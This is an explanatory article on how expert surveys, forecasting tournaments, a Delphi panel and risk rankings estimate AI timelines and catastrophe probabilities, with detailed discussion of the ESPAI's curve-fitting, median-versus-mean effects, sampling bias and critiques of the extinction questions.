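# Expert elicitation of AI risk, and how quickly expert opinion tracks technical progress

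## What expert elicitation is and who is asked about AI

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge when data are scarce. In artificial intelligence, researchers use it to estimate when machines will outperform people at every kind of work, how quickly the technology will spread, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The results are dates, probabilities and ranks.

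A handful of organisations run the main exercises. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led a large Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings over repeated rounds, and published it in 2026. The World Economic Forum bases its yearly ranking of global risks on its Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS).

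### Why anyone asks for judgement

Insurers can price house fires because they have records of how many houses burn each year. A rough count is also possible for a few rare disasters. Williams, writing with FRI, describes how teams in the XPT estimated the risk of epidemics by looking through history for pathogens that had killed more than 1% of the world's population within five years. The teams most often put the yearly chance of such an event at 0.3% to 0.35%. If a yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives 21% to 24% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. But the teams disagreed about which centuries to include and how much modern medicine had changed the odds.

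The forecasters had less past data on bioweapons. Most counted only attacks that would have met the exact terms of the question, and for most of the bioweapons questions there were none. The formula then gives an estimate of zero, which is hardly sensible for a weapon that states have tried to build. The forecasters had to reason from other factors, such as the cost of making a pathogen and the motives of anyone who might release it.

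AI has never killed a large part of humanity, so a probability for such a catastrophe expresses a degree of belief, not an observed frequency. One traditional way to interpret a degree of belief is as a willingness to bet. A risk-neutral person who believes an event is 5% likely would pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens. To be consistent, they must give a 95% probability to the event not happening, and they cannot think extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100. But two people can follow all such rules, read the same evidence, and still answer 0.01% and 20%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed paper on the XPT, acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. Without past frequencies to constrain the answers, the results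 depend heavily on whom the organisers ask and how.

### Surveys, Delphi panels, tournaments and rankings

In a one-off survey, the organisers send a questionnaire to a list of people, each person answers alone, and the organisers combine the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked respondents to the 2023 ESPAI mostly for a future year, a probability, or a choice on a verbal scale (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts has repeated the survey with a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section), so results can shift between rounds because experts changed their minds or because different people responded.

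Some survey answers can be checked later. If a researcher predicts the year by which machines will be able to perform a particular task, others can check the prediction when that year arrives, provided everybody agrees on what counts as performing the task, which they often don't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Other answers can't be checked in this way. If a respondent says a scenario deserves "substantial" concern, no later event can prove the answer correct.

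In a Delphi panel, the organisers consult the same people several times. Panellists rate a set of items anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The output is a final set of ratings, usually with written arguments. The main AI example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri and 187 co-authors (2026). Noetel (2026), one of the co-authors, reports that the panel rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 risks, the vulnerability of different sectors and actors, who bears responsibility, and overall concern. The harm estimates cover the next five years, so by about 2030 somebody could compare the stated probabilities with events. The responsibility ratings can't be checked this way because they express a view about who ought to act.

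Before anyone forecasts in a forecasting tournament, the organisers write down what would count as a yes and what would count as a no. They later use these criteria to decide the answer, which is called the question's resolution. The XPT added persuasion to this design. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of subject specialists. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. The members of each merged group debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and gave written reasons as well as numbers.

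Checking the forecasts takes a long time, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's analysts had outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the next batch is due in 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who were involved in the tournament, had warned of this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* three months before it opened. They wrote that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes late and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

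LEAP combines features of surveys and tournaments. FRI questions the same panel of people repeatedly and uses tournament-style resolution criteria. Part of the participants' pay depends on how accurate their forecasts are. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with earlier surveys that paid people the same regardless of accuracy.

A risk ranking sorts a list of named dangers by how severe respondents rate each one. Its output is the hardest to check. If respondents place AI third, no event in the following years could prove that position right or wrong, because it also depends on how they felt about wars, floods and recessions. AI can rise in the ranking when worry about another danger eases, even if every respondent's concern about AI stays the same.

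| Instrument | When people answered | Who answered | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI (repeated survey) | 2016, 2022, autumn 2023, 2024 | AI researchers with papers at leading venues; 2,778 in 2023 | Years, probabilities, verbal scales |
| XPT (tournament) | June to October 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Probabilities and quantities, with written reasons |
| LEAP (panel) | Monthly waves since June 2025 | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public | Percentiles and probabilities, with written reasons |
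| 2026 Delphi study | Three rounds in late 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Ratings of probability, severity, vulnerability, responsibility and concern |
| GRPS (ranking) | Every year | Leaders and specialists from business, government, academia and civil society; the number varies | Severity ratings, sorted into ranks |

Summaries of the XPT disagree about whether it had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. Williams gives the first version and also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament, which a group of 80 could not have done, so the reversed version is a mistake.

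The table gives the dates on which people answered, which can be long before publication. AI Impacts collected its 2023 answers in the autumn, released a preprint in January 2024, and published the paper in a journal in October 2025. The XPT's journal article appeared in 2025, three years after the forecasts. The Delphi panel's answers were published about half a year after they were collected. LEAP began in June 2025, and FRI published its first three waves that November. People also keep citing old answers after newer ones have been collected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models and checked by staff. In early 2026, it treated the autumn 2023 answers as the latest large expert survey, although AI Impacts had collected another round in 2024.

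### Who counts as an expert

In expert elicitation, an expert is a person whom the organisers judge to have relevant knowledge of the subject, and organisers use very different tests to decide this. The 2023 ESPAI counted people as experts if they had a peer-reviewed publication in the previous year at one of six AI venues. This test selects people with first-hand knowledge of the technology. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these experts in AI research may lack any particular skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape how AI develops.

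FRI recruited a wider range of experts for LEAP. Murphy and colleagues sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Their paper's breakdown lists 61 computer scientists, 66 economists, 57 employees of AI companies and 96 policy researchers, a total of 280, but its abstract gives 339 experts. The Delphi panel included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press report on the study.

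The label "expert" can cover junior people and very small groups. Of the 80 experts in the XPT, 14 counted as specialists in biological risk. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and seven of the 14 completed the closing survey. FRI had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as a representative sample of the field. In reply to a reader, FRI's staff said they would expect the group's members to worry more about catastrophe than people attending a global health security conference. Similar recruitment could bias a panel on AI in the same direction, since concern about disaster is a common reason for entering that field.

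A superforecaster is someone chosen for a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, regardless of their subject knowledge. The term comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Murphy and colleagues apply it to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournaments, or who later performed very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Williams acknowledges that it is still unclear whether this skill carries over to events decades away.

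### Terms for machines and for numbers

Most measurements of what AI can do use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems, or the same company's systems from different years, can be compared on the same test. FrontierMath, a benchmark that appears in the LEAP questions, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days.

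A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds either 50% or 80% of the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

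The ESPAI questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist without changing how most offices work. They also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which they call full automation of labour. Many other writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed meaning. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that match people at most economically valuable work, a less demanding standard than every task.

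Studies also define "catastrophe" differently. IDM gives the Delphi study's threshold as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. FRI's threshold in the XPT was the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean roughly 800 million people. The two studies' probabilities of catastrophe therefore refer to very different events.

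The median and the mean are two kinds of average that summarize many answers as one number. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%, almost entirely because of the person who answered 40%. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of nine, so a headline that gives "the experts' estimate" without naming the average could mislead readers.

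When forecasters divide 100% among several outcomes, the median answers may not add up to 100%. For example, if three forecasters split their answers among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to only 50%. Means always add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues use them for questions of this type and report medians for most others.

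A single person's forecast also has a median. LEAP participants asked about a future quantity give several percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value they think the actual figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and the 50th is their own median. "The median expert's forecast" is then usually the middle value of these personal medians.

### Technology, opinion and outcome

The state of the technology, the recorded opinion about it and the eventual outcome are easy to confuse because all three can be the same kind of number. One LEAP question, for example, is about the FrontierMath score that AI systems will reach by 2030. The best score on the day of a test describes the state of the technology. The forecast an expert gave in 2025 is a recorded opinion, and it stays the same until FRI asks again. The score that counts under the question's resolution criteria is the outcome.

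Opinion lag is the delay between a change in what AI systems can do and the matching change in experts' recorded judgements. It shows whether experts have kept up with the technology. Finding out whether they were right requires comparing their opinions with outcomes, because a panel can revise its answers promptly after every new model and still forecast badly, or never revise them and turn out to have been right.

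Knowledge of the technology is imperfect too. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to separate better systems from worse ones. A flat score near the maximum may therefore hide further progress. Test questions also leak into the material companies use to train their models, so a rising score may overstate what a system can do.

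A few questions resolve according to someone's opinion. One XPT question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel to forecast whether the average panellist in 2030 will choose the slow, moderate or rapid description of AI progress. Both questions have clear resolution criteria, so FRI will be able to score the answers. The scores will measure how well people predicted a later judgement about AI, which may differ from how well they predicted AI itself.

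## How a survey turns answers into a date or a probability

The two best-known results of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI are a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. To get the 2047 date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The 5% figure is the median answer. Both results depend on who replied and on how AI Impacts worded the questions, and a change of wording can move the date by decades.

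### From a list of authors to a set of replies

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by where they publish. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The team collected about 21,800 names from work published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066. To see whether the wider list had shifted the results, the team compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full 2023 sample and found very similar opinions where it checked.

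AI Impacts also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. Its results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reports that it offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, and the survey closed nine days later. About 1,600 of the addresses failed. Of the researchers at the remaining addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

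The next round, in December 2024, had a lower response rate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. The team kept 1,580 of those respondents after removing people they had invited by mistake. They published the results in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting the answers.

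To keep these surveys short, the software gives each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour, and each of 39 narrower tasks got around 250 estimates. People answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, so some readers have been wrong to infer from the small counts that most respondents skipped the hard ones.

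### Three points and a curve

AI Impacts doesn't ask people simply to name a year. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats that the software assigns at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

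The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, to each person's three points. The chance of the event happening around time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*), and the accumulated chance climbs from 0% today towards 100%. A computer searches for the shape and scale that minimize the squared gaps between this accumulated curve and the three stated points. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, explains the fitting step and cites the 2016 ESPAI for it.

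Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The simplest gamma curve, with a shape of 1, can match the 50% answer exactly, but it then gives 16% at 5 years and 88% at 60. Adjusting the shape brings the curve closer to the answers, but with only two adjustable numbers to fit three points, it will usually still miss slightly.

To combine the responses, AI Impacts averages the heights of all the respondents' curves in each year. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. This is neither the mean nor the median of the dates people gave. For example, if three respondents' curves all have a shape of 1 and reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years, the median of those dates is 20 years and the mean is about 77, but the average curve reaches 50% after roughly 25 years.

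Averaging the curves has the clear advantage that it can handle answers of "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. If the third respondent switches from 200 years to never, the mean of the three dates jumps to more than 33 million years. The average curve still reaches 50% after 29 years, and would even if AI Impacts recorded "never" as a billion years.

Zhang and colleagues preferred a different rule. They took the median of respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters and drew a single curve from the two, because earlier research had found this more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. With this rule, they got a 50% date for HLMI of 2058 from the 2016 ESPAI answers, while Grace and colleagues give 2061 for the same survey. The choice of averaging rule therefore makes little difference to the 50% date, but it matters more at the ends of the curve,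 because the median rule produces a steeper curve.

The gamma curve is a stronger assumption. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never happen. It also supplies probabilities for years that AI Impacts never asked about. The 2023 survey's date for full automation of labour is 2116, but the half of the sample who got the fixed-years format gave no probability for any year after 2073, so their probabilities for later years come from the shape of the curve.

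The team first had to clean the data. Some respondents entered a calendar year ("2033") instead of a number of years ("10"). Another 196 gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, which is impossible because an event that has happened by the earlier date has also happened by the later one. The team removed those answers.

The question format affects the result much more than the averaging rule does. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34. The software assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2019. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts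 weights them equally, and its combined date of 2047 depends partly on that choice. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts uses both formats each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to explain. HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. According to Portfolio, the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

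Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the dates. But the software chose who got which question, so differences between the two groups can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations but say they don't know the cause.

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or some other collapse might give a later date for full automation. But they would have to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years.

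The full-automation question also has a different lead-up. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate, they may give a later date for all jobs. The occupations they named fell most often in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own profession.

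Some respondents may also associate occupations with physical work and tasks with thinking, or read full automation as the date when employers will have replaced everyone. AI Impacts tells them to ignore adoption, but people don't always follow instructions. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in their review of AGI forecasting, where they described the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing about the survey can misread the question, respondents who spend 15 minutes on it probably can too.

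Nobody has run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations, for example by giving some respondents the full-automation question without the list of jobs. A reader who sees only the 2047 date doesn't learn that the same survey produced a date in the next century for nearly the same question.

### The middle answer and the average answer

For the extinction questions, respondents type a percentage, and AI Impacts reports the median and the mean without fitting any curves. If three people answer 1%, 5% and 45%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17%.

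The 2023 answers to the most general extinction question look a lot like this example. The mean was 16.2%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The table shows this question alongside three related ones from the same survey.

| What respondents gave a probability for in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
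| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median can also exaggerate a change. If the middle person in the three-person example moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 17% to 18.7%. The real figures moved in a similar way between 2023 and 2024. Portfolio reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and its 2024 mean of 18.3% is about two points above the 2023 figure. When AI Impacts combined the 2024 answers to all three extinction wordings, 51% of respondents had given at least 10%. If that share had been slightly smaller, the combined median would have been below 10%. Because people like round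 numbers, a median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10%.

Neither average shows how much researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 answers, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything may be too strong, but the views were far apart.

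Respondents to the "extremely bad" question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answer for "extremely bad" is the same as the median for the general question, but the mean is much lower. Perhaps having to leave room for the other four outcomes discourages very high answers. The medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75%, which is a real example of the problem with medians described in the previous section.

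Two results in the table are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than AI causing that outcome in any way. But the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median and mean, perhaps because naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to picture. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys therefore means little, since rewording a question within one survey can produce a difference that large in the wrong direction.

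### Who replies and who never gets the email

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites don't reply, and their answers could differ from those of the researchers who do. The team checked for this in several ways in 2023, including by looking up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

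Unequal response rates distort a result only if the groups also disagree, and the groups mostly agreed about extinction. The median estimate was 5% among researchers in both academia and industry. AI Impacts found that 59% of people with over 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, close to the 57.8% for everyone. The share was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median for extinction was 10%. A sample with more of these researchers would therefore have produced slightly more alarming results.

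These checks can't detect a bias in the list itself. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. An OpenAI employee who publishes nothing is never invited, so they don't count as a non-respondent.

It isn't clear how much the absence of company staff from the ESPAI matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. If that holds more widely, adding company staff to the ESPAI would make its forecast dates earlier, but 25 interviews are too few to measure the difference. FRI found no systematic disagreement between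 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in the first three waves of LEAP. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents in that panel worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison isn't really a test of frontier-lab opinion.

Estimates can differ greatly depending on who is surveyed. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. That median is five times the ESPAI's 2023 median and two and a half times its December 2024 median.

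The wording differed slightly, since the summit's question covered any cause and the ESPAI's covers only AI. The answers are also more recent. But most of the gap probably comes from who attended the summit, and the organisers acknowledged that the sample leans towards people already convinced of the danger. The attendees could still be right, since they may have thought about the question more than anyone. But the 25% and 5% figures, both attributed to "AI experts", describe two different populations.

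### The argument over the extinction questions

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave some replies in that article and a longer defence in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear catastrophe, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about the long-run impact of HLMI does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a sceptic can answer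 0%. Grace adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction.

Dietterich's refusal points to a more serious problem. If researchers who dislike the extinction questions stay away, the remaining answers will overstate concern. Grace acknowledges that some people decline for this reason, and mentions a tiny informal poll in which they made up about 10% of non-respondents. She doubts that the true figure is so high. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, so most people have no reason to expect questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, which suggests that the questions drove few people away.

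Grace's best evidence addresses the worry that people who fear AI are especially keen to respond. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm about it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a somewhat higher median of 9%. This is good support for the median but weaker support for the mean, which a small group of very worried people could still raise. It also doesn't show how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ, which would be a direct test.

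Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might well have rated present-day harms above extinction. Grace defends the list by arguing that inviting every reachable author at named venues is more transparent than picking experts by hand. That is a fair point about procedure, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint, because somebody still has to choose the venues. Mitchell also guessed that busy senior people would ignore the email. The response rates suggest that she was right, though comparing answers by citation count shows that this made little difference to the results.

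Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes on paying respondents to reduce bias. The team registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so critics can recalculate the results without having to trust her motives. But they can't find out from the data how people would have answered different questions, and a funder's interests would be most likely to influence the choice of questions.

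The most fundamental objection is that the answers may be guesses based on little analysis. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey doesn't require them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the extinction questions don't specify how the disaster would happen. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage.

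Grace doubts that the same thing happened in her survey. She argues that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and is unlikely to type 5. She also notes that people who have thought more about the subject give higher numbers, whereas this theory implies they would have come across other rare events and lowered theirs. Both are reasonable arguments against a rounding error, but they don't rule out that many respondents have no settled probability in mind and base their answers on cues in the form.

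Grace calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and accepts that the questions leave it unclear how many people had literal extinction in mind and how many had some other permanent loss of power. Her case for the survey is that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and thousands of answers show that this is false. The answers are good evidence that some AI researchers do worry about it, but much weaker evidence that the true probability of catastrophe is near 5%.

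### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even when respondents understand a question, the people who write up the results can misdescribe the answer, as FRI did with one of the most widely quoted LEAP results. FRI gave respondents descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid description, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and shrinks years of research into days or weeks. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

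Experts forecast the share of votes that the rapid scenario would receive, and their average forecast was 23%. In November 2025, FRI reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and nobody can calculate the 90% from the 55% alone.

Two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The same answer can therefore mean a 23% probability of rapid progress or a probability of zero. The original wording was also flawed because a panellist could choose "rapid" as the closest of the three descriptions even if much of it hadn't come true.

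Readers pointed out both problems, and FRI corrected its report and its online summary. The corrected versions state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is harder to read than the original, which continued to circulate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the 23% figure as a probability in a blog post that December.

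## How a Delphi panel works: 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Members of a Delphi panel never meet, but they learn the reasons behind one another's estimates, whereas a researcher who takes part in the ESPAI answers alone and never learns why a colleague gave a number ten times higher. Staff at RAND developed the method in the early 1950s. *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of its uses, traces the name to the oracle of ancient Greece and identifies the first notable application as a Cold War project funded by the US Air Force. RAND had earlier studied how best to combine several tipsters' forecasts of horse races, which were convenient to study because the results came in within a day.

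Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the method's aim as getting the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. They sent the experts a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds.

### What each step does

The organisers ask every expert to answer in private, then share opinions with the group without naming who gave them. In a meeting, people may defer to a famous professor or to whoever talks most, and may stick to a bad answer because they have defended it in public. Anonymity removes much of that pressure. It also hides useful information, because a panellist can't tell whether an unsigned comment about bioweapons came from a virologist.

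The organisers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, usually with some of the reasons. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, noted that this feedback was mostly statistical. A panellist who sees the summary may realise that they misread the question or overlooked a fact. But the summary also lets the organisers influence the result, because they choose which arguments to pass on and how to condense them.

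Next, the experts revise their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version in which the organisers asked anyone whose estimate fell outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) to defend or reconsider it. This can bring out knowledge that only one panellist has. But defending an unusual estimate takes extra work, so a busy panellist can save time by moving inside the range.

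Finally, the organisers need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds, as in Helmer-Hirschberg's version with four questionnaires, or continue until the experts agree or their answers stop changing. A fixed number of rounds may end while people are still changing their minds. Continuing until people agree will probably produce agreement whether or not anyone has learned anything. Some organisers don't aim for agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round "Policy Delphi" on European AI governance partly to find out where policymakers, researchers and NGOs disagreed.

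Dalkey reported that in most of RAND's experiments opinions converged strongly, with the spread of answers shrinking from round to round. But the spread can shrink even if nobody offers a new fact or argument. Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The organisers tell them only the median, 10%, and everybody moves halfway towards it. The answers are now 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 35%. The gap between the highest and lowest has fallen from 58 points to 29, and the mean has fallen from 19.4% to 14.7%. Dropout can have a similar effect. If nobody moves, but the person who answered 60% gets tired of defending it and leaves, the gap shrinks to 18 points and the mean falls to about 9%.

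Moving towards the group can be reasonable, because other experts may know things you don't and ignoring their answers would be overconfident. But you can't tell from the final numbers whether panellists learned something or simply conformed. To find out, organisers could show some panellists only the reasons and others only the statistics, then compare how far the two sets of panellists move.

RAND also published a harsh critique of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. *Delphi Critique* makes the same case, and its list of faults includes "manipulated group suggestion", choosing experts in ways nobody could replicate, and getting answers from experts that are usually indistinguishable from laypeople's. These objections make agreement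 in the last round weak evidence of accuracy, especially if the organisers don't publish the earlier rounds. They don't prove that Delphi panels forecast badly, because that depends on the panels' track record.

### Recruiting the 2026 panel

Saeri and colleagues defined an expert more clearly than Sackman might have expected. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 experts, 228 met both conditions.

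The panel's recruitment is harder to replicate. The team invited 826 experts from its own database or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panellists came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Among those who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, though a core team of five designed the study and analysed the answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but according to the paper, the bank didn't influence the analysis.

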